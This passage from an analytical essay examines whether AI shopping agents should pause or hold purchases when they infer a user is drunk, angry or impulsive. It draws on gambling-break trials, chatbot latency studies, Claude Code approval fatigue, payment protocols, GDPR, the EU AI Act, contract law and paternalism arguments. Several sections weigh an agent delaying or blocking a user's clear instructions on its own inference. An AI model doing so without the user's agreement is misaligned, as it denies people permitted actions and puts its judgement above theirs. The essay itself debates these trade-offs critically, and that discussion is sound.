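| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |

The same-day effect is large, and it is hard to see what else could have caused it so suddenly. But part of it comes from how the researchers counted. A player who made a tenth deposit at 11:30 p.m. couldn't make another until 12:30 a.m. the next day, so he counted as having stopped. Players whose break fell between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. were more likely than others to deposit again that day, perhaps because they had most of the day left.

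The next-day figures suggest the break ended many sessions but didn't change players' habits. Players were no less likely to deposit the following day, and slightly more likely to bet. Some may have come back to use the money from the tenth deposit, which 45% of players had left untouched. The break didn't seem to discourage people from reaching ten deposits either, since they did so 1,461 times before the rule and 1,533 times after it. The study had no control group. It also followed only one company's sites, so it can't show whether players spent the hour on a competitor's site, which would be easy for the many problem gamblers who already use several companies' sites.

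A randomised trial in Norway gives stronger evidence, though about shorter breaks. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,234 customers of the state operator Norsk Tipping. After an hour of continuous play, each player had to take a break of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes, assigned at random. Longer breaks led people to stay away for longer once the break was over. The effect was strongest for players who normally resumed at once, whose pause grew by 1,863% in the 15-minute group.

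That percentage is so large because these players had typically gone back to gambling about ten seconds after a break ended. Nearly twenty times as long is only three or four minutes. Auer and Griffiths report that the median extra pause across all players in the 15-minute group was just over six minutes. Once people resumed, they bet as much as before. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, the first report of the trial, presents this as good news because longer breaks had at least not led to heavier betting.

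Most of the effect disappeared when the experiment ended and everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had had more than nine 15-minute breaks kept part of it, with pauses 60% to 66% longer than they would otherwise have been. About 97% of players in every group were still gambling with Norsk Tipping afterwards, so the longer breaks didn't drive customers away permanently. However, Hopfgartner and colleagues couldn't rule out that some had visited other sites during a break.

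In the same study, players who clicked a "logout" button on the break message stayed away longest, and more people clicked it when the break was longer. Those players may have been ready to stop anyway, but the result resembles the finding on one sec, where the chance to back out mattered more than the wait.

A break might make an urge worse. Auer and Griffiths describe a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Those who then had an eight-minute break reported more craving than those who had three minutes or none. The students had hardly begun to play, though, so their craving may have been closer to boredom or annoyance at the interruption. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that a three-minute break slowed the betting of 74 regular gamblers during losing runs. The two results are hard to reconcile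 with much confidence, but an agent would be wise not to show a countdown beside a picture of the item the user wants to buy.

### Cooling-off periods for loans and investments

Consumer finance uses longer pauses, which can come before or after the commitment. British borrowers can withdraw from most consumer credit agreements within 14 days. They must tell the lender and, since they often have the money by then, repay it with interest. Since October 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, has made customers who are new to a cryptocurrency firm wait at least 24 hours before they can invest through it.

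The right to withdraw from a loan works like an undo window, because the loan stands unless the borrower cancels it. The crypto rule works like an overnight hold, because no purchase happens unless the customer acts. People in a bad state may make little use of a right to withdraw, since many of those surveyed by Money and Mental Health preferred to forget a purchase they regretted.

Both rules apply friction uniformly. A 24-hour wait makes sense for a first investment, which is rare and seldom urgent, but users wouldn't accept it for every purchase an agent makes. An agent would have to reserve waits of this length for a few requests, chosen by value, type or the user's apparent state.

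### Delays in AI chats

Experiments with chatbots come closer to an agent's setting, although the participants were writing and asking for advice rather than buying things. These experiments provide little evidence that people think when software makes them wait.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did short tasks with GPT-4o, which was made to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how many requests people made or how often they edited them. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan the next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited nine seconds.

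The delay did change what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20, although the same model had written all the answers. Nearly a third of those who noticed the delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Ratings of trustworthiness didn't differ significantly. Still, if a shopping agent silently waits 20 seconds before it recommends the guitar, the user may conclude that it has researched the purchase carefully, so an agent that pauses for the user's benefit should explain that this is why it is pausing.

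A delay may work better if it ends only when the user has done some thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 398 people, most of whom wrote an essay on the four-day working week with help from a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot would discuss ideas from the start but would not write text until the draft contained a position and an argument for it. A comparison group got the writing feature after the same delays, regardless of what they had written.

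The people who had to earn the feature sent more messages, an average of 7.7 compared with 5.4. They were also faster at finding errors in AI-written passages in a later task. But the AI's words made up about the same share of the final essays in both groups, 27% and 25%, compared with 47% for people who had the writing feature from the beginning. Withholding the feature seems to have reduced copying whether or not people had to earn it.

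This study comes closest to directly testing friction that adapts to the user against a delay of equal length, but it has weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited the comparison group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Of its 94 members, 34 submitted without getting the writing feature, 14 of them because of a software fault. The adaptive friction was also easy to target, because the software could read the draft to see whether the writer had formed an argument. An agent can't tell from a one-line order whether the buyer is drunk.

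Friction can also outweigh the benefit of an AI's help. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* compared six kinds of friction in short writing tasks with 24 people. With an ordinary chatbot, a task took 3.15 minutes on average. Every kind of friction increased the time and effort, and made the task slower than writing without AI. The slowest, which required prompts of at least 20 words, more than doubled the time, and one participant got past it by adding strings of repeated letters. If a shopping agent becomes slower than the shop's website, users will buy from the website instead, without any pause.

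### Habituation and approval fatigue

People tend to respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, as they did in Twitter's trial. Psychologists call this habituation. *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, an experiment with built-in iPhone features, reports that participants' old habits began to return after a few days.

Users of one sec also abandoned a smaller share of their attempts to open apps over time, with the steepest drop at the start. One participant told Haliburton and colleagues, "I think my brain has gotten used to the waiting." Others gave a more positive explanation, saying they had stopped opening apps absent-mindedly and so really did want to use the app when the prompt appeared.

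The number of openings can help separate these explanations. Suppose someone tries to open Instagram 20 times a day and turns back eight times, so she opens it 12 times. If her absent-minded attempts gradually disappear, she might try 13 times and turn back once. The share of attempts she abandons has dropped from 40% to 8%, but she still opens the app 12 times. If she had only got used to the prompt, she would still try 20 times, and openings would rise to 19. In both one sec studies attempts fell substantially, so habituation can't be the full explanation. But people who got thoroughly used to the prompt may have deleted one sec, and the longer study would have missed them because it recruited only people who still had it.

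The clearest figures for AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the agent asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, and that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the approval rate at 97%.

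Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic points out, so a rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. A better measure is how often they catch a dangerous command. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports a test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after more than 50 earlier prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. These figures come second-hand from a company's blog, but the fall within a session is what we would expect from habituation.

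Hyrax also cites Anthropic's data on the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably pay more attention to a plan because it appears less often and describes something they care about. A shopping agent might likewise do better to show one summary of a whole trip than to ask separately about the train, the hotel and the museum tickets.

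Habituation is one of the better arguments for pausing only when a user seems impulsive, emotional or impaired. The detector from the earlier example flags about 11% of requests, so a user who buys five things a week would see a pause roughly once a fortnight. If the agent asked about every purchase, the same user would see about ten prompts in that time. If the agent uses both, users will automatically click through a late-night pause that looks just like the everyday confirmation box, so the pause needs a different form, such as a hold.

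### What agents ask about now

Mboizi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that Claude Code could generally read files freely but might stop to ask before modifying or moving them. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most paying individuals and teams, which cut the routine prompts but kept automatic security checks. This is selective friction in a widely used product, but it depends on how dangerous the command is, not on whether the programmer is tired or angry.

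The main consumer assistants also began with rules based on the type of action, which would apply in the same way whatever the user's state. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the system to ask permission before actions with real consequences, such as a purchase. The user had to watch some tasks, such as sending email, and the agent was meant to refuse high-risk ones, such as bank transfers. Anthropic's browser agent, released as a test version the following month, asked before it bought or published anything or shared personal data. Google's Gemini Agent, released in November 2025, asked for confirmation before making purchases or sending messages.

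Payment protocols, the technical rules that agents, shops and payment companies use to exchange orders, add limits on the amount charged. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In the launch version, the shop sends ChatGPT the items, price and delivery options, and the user reviews and confirms the order. The payment company then issues a token, a stand-in for the card number, which works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. If the user has confirmed a $900 guitar, the shop can't use the token to charge $1,200. The limit protects the user from the shop and the agent, but it doesn't stop the user from confirming a purchase they will regret.

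Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in the same month. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. If the user is present, the agent shows them a finished cart and they sign a mandate for those items at that price. If the user will be away, they sign a different mandate in advance with conditions, such as "buy this guitar if it drops below $800 this month", and the agent can complete the purchase once they are met. The user sets the value limit, and the advance signature replaces confirmation at the time of purchase.

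No deployed shopping agent appears to slow a purchase because it infers that the user is drunk, angry or acting on impulse. OpenAI's description of its distress detection covers changing ChatGPT's replies and alerting a trusted contact, but not holding an order. *Before You Scroll Again* reports that even the tools people install to control their phone use generally respond to behaviour, such as time spent in an app, rather than to the user's internal state. Some do adapt to the user. The paper cites one, Time2Stop, whose changing triggers worked better than fixed rules.

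A developer could add a state-contingent pause to either payment protocol without redesigning it, since the agent can wait before asking for the confirmation or signature. With advance mandates, the pause would have to come at the signing, since that is when the user decides. Otherwise, a user who signs a generous mandate while drunk may find the agent still spending under it a week later, after they have forgotten about it.

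## Privacy and the law on inferring a person's state

An agent that slows down only for drunk, angry or impulsive users still has to monitor everyone to find them. In the earlier example, the detector read all 1,000,000 requests, 99% of which came from people who weren't impaired. Pausing the flagged users averted 1,600 losses of £100, so the detector read 625 requests for each loss averted. A rule that requires confirmation for every payment above $500 needs only the payment amount.

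Comparing users with their own baseline also requires months of records, nearly all from ordinary days, so nobody can choose to be monitored only when drunk. Someone who never drinks supplies as much data to a drunkenness detector as a heavy drinker does, but doesn't benefit, because any alarm it raises about them is false.

### What the signals also reveal

The same records expose facts that have nothing to do with whether the user should buy a guitar tonight.

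| Signal | State the agent looks for | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of requests | Tiredness, drunkenness | Night work, a new baby, or the meals before dawn that many Muslims eat during Ramadan |
| Purchases | A spending spree | Pregnancy, a gambling addiction, donations to a church |
| Wording | Anger, distress | A break-up, depression, sexual orientation |
| Typing | Drunkenness | A tremor, or the side effects of a medicine |
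| Walking and location | Drunkenness | An injury, multiple sclerosis, visits to a clinic or mosque |

Changes in what a user buys can reveal as much as the purchases themselves. A user who stops buying wine may be pregnant or recovering from alcoholism, and one who starts buying food for one person may have just separated from a partner. A detector that looks for departures from a user's baseline is good at picking up such changes. The records also cover people who never gave consent, such as a friend or landlord whose messages the user pastes in.

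A wrong inference can do harm as well. Suppose an agent logs a mother as "probably drunk" on 14 nights, and her husband's lawyer obtains the log in a custody dispute. If only 7.5% of the detector's flags are correct, we would expect about 13 of the 14 entries to be false, but a court might still find the log persuasive.

### Selling to people at a weak moment

A company that scores users to detect when their judgement is poor can use the score to sell to them. In 2017 *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document about young users. Algorithms could work out from posts and contacts when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*. Advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Press Gazette reports that Facebook had prepared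 the document for a bank. *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) reports that the document drew on data from more than six million young people.

Facebook opened an investigation and denied that it offered tools for targeting people by their emotional state. The leak doesn't show that any advertiser used the analysis for such targeting. But someone at Facebook thought the idea would appeal to a bank, even when software was much worse at interpreting text than it is now.

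Marketers now openly recommend detecting hesitation. Search Engine Journal's *How AI Detects Customer Hesitation (And Converts It Into Sales)* suggests watching for shoppers who hover over a button, switch between price plans or come back to the site. The site might offer help to someone who has switched plans three times, and a 10% discount to a returning visitor who is still deciding. Some of this helps the customer, but a discount doesn't resolve doubts about whether a product will fit. One retailer reportedly gave people who lingered over size charts better information about fit, which raised the proportion who bought by 37% and cut returns by 22%, though these figures come from anonymised client data that outsiders can't check.

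A protective pause is supposed to make the user hesitate. If a user checks the price of a guitar three times at 1 a.m., an agent built to protect them could suggest waiting until morning, while an agent built to sell could respond to the same measurements by announcing that only two are left.

A detector too inaccurate to protect users from small losses could also still be profitable to a seller. Suppose a reminder makes an impaired user 20 percentage points more likely to buy, and the shop earns £40 on the sale. If there is a 7.5% chance that the user is impaired, the reminder is worth 0.075 × 0.2 × £40, or 60p, and sending it costs almost nothing. The same 7.5% chance didn't justify a pause over a £10 loss, because needless pauses annoy people.

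### Technical safeguards and a bar on other uses

One safeguard is to keep the signals on the user's phone, which can store the baseline, calculate the score and send the agent's server only an instruction to wait. This suits typing rhythm and walking, which the phone measures anyway. It protects wording and purchases much less, because most agents run on a company's servers, which receive the words and the order regardless. Instructions to wait can also reveal a pattern in the user's behavior if they arrive every Saturday at 1 a.m. The phone could avoid sending these instructions by holding the whole request until morning.

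A company can also keep less. A baseline doesn't require months of raw records, because software can update it from three numbers: the count of weeks n, the average m, and S, the sum of the squared differences from the average. When a new week brings x purchases, the software adds one to n and calculates

m_new = m_old + (x − m_old) / n

S_new = S_old + (x − m_old) × (x − m_new).

The standard deviation is the square root of S/(n − 1), where n is the number of weeks and S is the sum of squared deviations from the weekly mean, m. The bank customer who averaged 10 purchases a week over 12 weeks had an S of 26. After her week of 16 purchases, n is 13, m is about 10.5 and S is about 59. The bank can keep these three numbers and delete the purchase records. A thief who stole the numbers would learn how often she shops but not what she bought, such as a pregnancy test.

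But deleting records makes the detector harder to correct. The spree has raised the customer's standard deviation from about 1.5 to 2.2, so a second week of 16 purchases would score only 2.5 and trigger no alert. The bank couldn't later remove the spree from the baseline without the raw records. It would also struggle to explain an old alert to a customer who disputed it, or to test whether the alerts had helped anyone.

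A ban on other uses addresses the sales problem directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts companies from reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose, and it lets people stop companies from profiling them for direct marketing. British gambling operators must go further and stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, a duty explained in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*. Users can't see whether a company obeys such a ban, but an auditor could compare the offers that flagged and unflagged users receive, and ask the company to explain if flagged users got more offers at night.

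The agent can also show its inference to the user, for example with "I've paused this because it's late and it's your fourth order in an hour." This lets a night worker correct a wrong inference, and lets any user notice that the agent monitors more than they had realised. Naming the evidence is better than saying the user seems drunk, which would insult someone with a speech impediment. Either message could embarrass someone whose partner can see the screen, and users who know the trigger can learn to avoid it.

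When an agent runs on a company's servers, the company will hold much of the data whether or not it has the agent pause, so the ban on using that data for other purposes probably matters most.

### GDPR Articles 9 and 22

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sensitive data includes data about health, sex life, sexual orientation and religious beliefs, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Article 9 doesn't mention emotions, and Sears and Zard (2023) argue that emotion data therefore lacks comprehensive protection. If a company infers that a user is angry, the inference is ordinary personal data, but if it infers that the user is manic, the inference is health data. A record of one drunken evening is harder to classify, but a record of heavy drinking over months probably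 counts as health data.

An agent may collect sensitive data even if it tries to infer only anger. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR covers information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when no prescription is needed. A baseline built from everything a person buys will almost certainly include such purchases.

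Explicit consent is the obvious legal basis for a consumer agent to infer a user's state, and the user can give it during set-up. But Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A user who agreed while sober to have her typing checked for signs of drinking can therefore withdraw when she is drunk and wants to buy a guitar, and the agent would have to stop checking. A spending cap avoids this problem because it needs no data about her state.

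Article 22 of the GDPR covers what the company does with a score. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Holding a guitar order for ten minutes is surely not that significant, but blocking a rent payment on the day it is due might be.

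Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can rely on an automated decision that significantly affects a user only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the user has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the user can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A company that blocks payments at 2 a.m. would need someone available to hear an objection while lifting the block could still help the user. If the decision uses sensitive data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept stricter conditions for sensitive data.

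A company that sells scores to shops could still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

The GDPR can restrict emotion detection even though it doesn't list emotions as a special category of data. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used software to analyse the emotions of people on recorded calls, partly to decide which unhappy customers to ring back. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, although it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and not as biometric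 data under Article 9.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly includes in its definition of consumer health data any health information that a company derives from other data with an algorithm. A shop that deduced a customer's pregnancy from ordinary grocery purchases would therefore be handling health data under the act.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which Article 3(39) defines as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data here means personal data produced by technically processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give voice and facial expressions as examples.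 They also count keystroke patterns, according to the law firm Freshfields. The guidelines aren't binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, so a court could disagree.

Written text isn't biometric, so it falls outside the definition of an emotion recognition system, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. Spending records and the time of a request aren't biometric either. An agent would therefore be an emotion recognition system if it detected fury from how hard and fast a user typed a resignation letter, but not if it detected the same fury from the words. The words may well reveal more about the user, so the legal definition is a poor guide to how intrusive a system is.

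The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, according to the part of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*. Drunkenness is more like fatigue than anger, so an agent that listened for slurred speech only to detect drinking would probably fall outside the definition, but it would be covered if it also treated a raised voice as a sign of anger.

Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, so a typing record too crude to identify anyone could be biometric under the AI Act but not the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under recital 14 of the AI Act, the Act's definition should be read in light of the GDPR's, which could exclude many systems from the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The Commission prefers the broader reading, without the identification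 condition.

The EU amended the Act's timetable in July 2026, in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules most relevant to an agent now apply from these dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
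| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for other emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |

The workplace ban would prevent a European employer from giving staff an email agent that holds messages when their typing seems angry. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission interprets it narrowly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer couldn't justify the agent as a way to prevent expensive mistakes or fraud. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't count as medical. The employer could still check the wording of emails, subject to the GDPR. The ban doesn't protect customers, even when the system is used in a shop where other people work.

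For consumers, the main protection in force is the duty to inform. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the operator must tell people about the system no later than their first interaction with it. The notice must be clear, and *AI Act Articles 50(3) And 50(4) Transparency Obligations* (Scannell, 2026) gives the example of a pop-up before a video game that tracks players' emotions. A shopping agent could satisfy this duty with one message during set-up. The duty covers the fact that the system is operating, so the operator needn't tell users when it classifies them as angry.

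High-risk status will bring heavier duties, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. A system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Developers update agents so often that few could rely on this exemption for long, but it gives them a reason to launch early.

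### Exploiting vulnerable users

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. A user who is only drunk or furious belongs to none of these groups. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover loneliness or grievances either, because anyone may experience them. It does count some temporary conditions, such as unemployment and excessive debt. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could protect someone with bipolar disorder if an agent steered them into spending during a manic episode.

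Even then, the system must substantially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Buying a $20 shirt wouldn't qualify as significant harm, but losing one's savings could. One example in the Commission's guidelines closely resembles a protective agent that starts selling. In it, a system that recognises emotions to support people with mental disabilities in daily life also manipulates them into buying expensive products with unrealistic promises about their mental health.

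The AI Act's ban on subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques may still help users outside the protected groups, though it also requires significant harm. Neither this ban nor the one covering those groups depends on the company's intention. If a sales algorithm learned by trial and error to send loan offers to people when they were most desperate, the company could still be liable even though nobody had told the algorithm to do it. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

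Older consumer law is better suited to ordinary losses. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from influencing a purchase by knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. It does not require significant harm or limit protection to a closed list of vulnerable groups. Proving what a trader knew is usually difficult, but a stored impairment score would be useful evidence.

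### Laws that require detection

European law mostly restricts what companies may infer about people, but some other governments require companies to look for signs of danger. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer them to crisis services. They must also remind users, at least every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human.

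California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone, and must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

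Both laws exclude software used only for customer service, so they probably don't cover a plain shopping agent. They concern serious danger that users express in words, which large AI developers already use distress classifiers to detect. The reminders depend on session length, as ChatGPT's break reminders do.

China's approach is broader. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies published interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), users' emotional dependence was one of the risks that prompted the measures.

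The draft that Chinese regulators released for comment in December 2025 would have explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a conversation suggested a serious risk to the user's life, health or property, the service would have had to offer comfort and point to professional help. It would also have had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Chinese regulators often revise drafts, so this wording isn't a reliable guide to the final duties. The reference to property is still notable because the New York and California laws contain nothing about users who are about to ruin themselves financially.

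A company can meet duties like these mostly by reading text, so the AI Act's rules on biometric data wouldn't necessarily apply. The GDPR is a greater obstacle in Europe because an inference that someone is suicidal concerns their health. The company would need explicit consent or another exception, and the exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent.

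### Contracts with drunk customers and the duty to act

Contract law has long dealt with people who make bargains while drunk. In England, they can cancel a contract they were too drunk to understand if the other party knew this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule. It also covers people who understand the deal but can't act reasonably, and it requires only that the other party had reason to know of their condition. The contract stands until the drunk party cancels it, and someone who keeps what they bought after sobering up may lose the right to cancel.

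The legal threshold for being too drunk to make a contract is high. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man sold his farm for $50,000 by signing the back of a restaurant bill during an evening of drinking. He later claimed that he had been drunk and joking, but the court enforced the sale because he had understood what he was doing. Many people over the legal limit for driving could say what they were buying and for how much, so an alarm from a drunkenness detector is weak evidence that a user lacked the capacity to make a contract.

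Who operates the detector also matters. If an independent agent infers that a user is drunk and orders the guitar anyway, the shop sees an ordinary order and has no reason to doubt it. If the shop runs the agent, the score may give the shop reason to know about the customer's condition. One alarm from a detector with 7.5% precision wouldn't prove much, but an alarm followed by a rambling voice message might. This gives sellers an incentive not to check customers' condition, or to delete scores quickly. Short retention protects privacy, but it can also destroy evidence a customer would need to cancel a purchase.

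A right to cancel a contract doesn't include a right to a pause before making it, and courts have been reluctant to impose a general duty to protect adults from their own decisions. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost about A$20.5 million claimed that a casino had exploited his addiction. Australia's High Court rejected the claim, holding that the casino would be liable only if it actually knew of a special disadvantage or deliberately ignored it. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's clear instructions promptly, whether or not the payment is wise.

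A detector could change the outcome of a case like Kakavas's, because a company that has recorded a customer's impairment can less easily deny knowing about it. An AI agent isn't a bank, and its developer can reserve a right to pause in the terms of service. But if the agent delays a user's instructions without that right, the developer may be in breach, for instance if a false alarm makes the user miss a deadline.

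A promise to protect the user can create a narrower duty. In *Calvert v William Hill*, decided by England's Court of Appeal in 2008, a gambler had asked a bookmaker to stop accepting his telephone bets, and an employee had agreed. The bookmaker kept accepting them, and the gambler lost about £2 million. The trial judge found that the bookmaker had taken on a duty to exclude him from telephone betting. He recovered no damages, however, because the courts concluded that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. A user who sued because an agent failed to pause a late-night purchase as promised could face the same objection, since the user could have bought the item directly from the shop's website that night.

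## Is it paternalistic to slow people down according to their state?

Courts rarely require companies to protect adults from their own decisions, but a company can choose to build an agent that does so. Some users will object that their decisions are none of the company's business. This is an objection to paternalism, which roughly means limiting someone's freedom or autonomy for their own good and without their consent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute the term's exact boundaries. An agent is being paternalistic if it understands an order but holds it because the user seems drunk, unless the user has agreed to such holds. Asking whether it has understood the order isn't paternalistic, because the agent is checking its own work. A paternalistic act can still be the right one, even though people often use the word as a criticism.

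The classic arguments about paternalism mostly concern laws, and breaking a law can lead to prison. An agent's pause is much milder, and a dissatisfied user can usually buy from the shop's website instead. This makes the pause easier to defend, though less so for someone whose disability makes websites hard to use.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. It may still advise and persuade them in matters that concern only themselves. Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

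An agent can seldom rely on this argument in full. Mill allowed force because there was no time for a warning, but an agent that controls when a payment goes out can always warn the user first. If harm is uncertain, Mill thought only the person taking the risk could judge whether it was worthwhile, so others should warn him and let him go. A late-night guitar purchase is at most a risk. By this reasoning, the agent should tell the user that the shop doesn't accept returns, then buy the guitar if the user still wants it.

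Mill made an exception for children, the delirious and people in a state of excitement or absorption "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A detector could matter here, because an agent that receives one typed line can't see that someone is delirious, as a bystander could. It is less clear how far the exception extends. The examples of children and the delirious suggest that Mill had serious impairment in mind, and probably not ordinary anger, although his wording, taken literally, would cover anyone slightly tired.

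Mill also opposed limiting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get. He objected that this inconvenienced everyone because some would abuse the easy access, and that it treated the working classes as children. A pause shown only to impaired users would avoid inconveniencing everyone else, if the detector were accurate enough. Mill did accept a restriction that applied only to someone convicted of drunken violence. But that restriction would follow a court's finding and protect other people, so it offers little support for acting on software's guess about a user who has harmed nobody.

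In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin separates two arguments in Mill's work, one utilitarian and the other based on the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin thinks the utilitarian argument can establish only a presumption against interference. A good detector could weaken that presumption by reducing how often the agent pauses by mistake. But it would not address the objection that a free choice deserves respect even when it is a mistake.

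### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, turned Mill's exceptions into a general principle, now known as soft paternalism. It lets a government stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism would sometimes override fully voluntary choices too.

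Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. His essay, reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists excitement, impetuousness and judgement clouded by alcohol among the things that make a choice less than fully voluntary. These match the emotional, impulsive and impaired users whom an agent might slow down. In *Harm to Self*, a later book, he argued that a choice must be more voluntary when the harm would be larger or harder to reverse. A drunk person's choice might therefore be voluntary enough for ordering a pizza but not for giving away their savings.

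Showing that someone is drunk isn't enough to justify stopping them. Feinberg thought that a drunk person should be free to walk home along a safe road, because even a substantially nonvoluntary choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to think it dangerous. He also admitted that a drunk or upset person might do the same thing when sober and calm. But if an act is plainly self-damaging and most calm people would never do it, it is reasonable to presume that the person wouldn't choose it in their right mind. Others can then hold the person back until evidence shows otherwise. The purpose is to find out whether the choice is really theirs, not whether it is wise.

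Buying a $900 guitar creates almost no presumption of this kind, since many calm people buy one. Feinberg's typical example was a man about to chop off his hand, and most of the evidence came from how odd the act was. With the guitar, the evidence would have to come almost entirely from signals about the user, and in the earlier example only 7.5% of flagged users were impaired. Detection is more useful when the request is already unusual, such as an order at 3 a.m. to send a pension to a stranger.

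Feinberg's argument also permits a pause only if it helps to establish whether the choice is voluntary. The arithmetic in Mail Goggles fits that purpose rather well. An overnight hold is harder to classify. If the user no longer wants the guitar at 9 a.m., that is some evidence that the earlier choice wasn't voluntary, but people also change their minds about fully voluntary choices.

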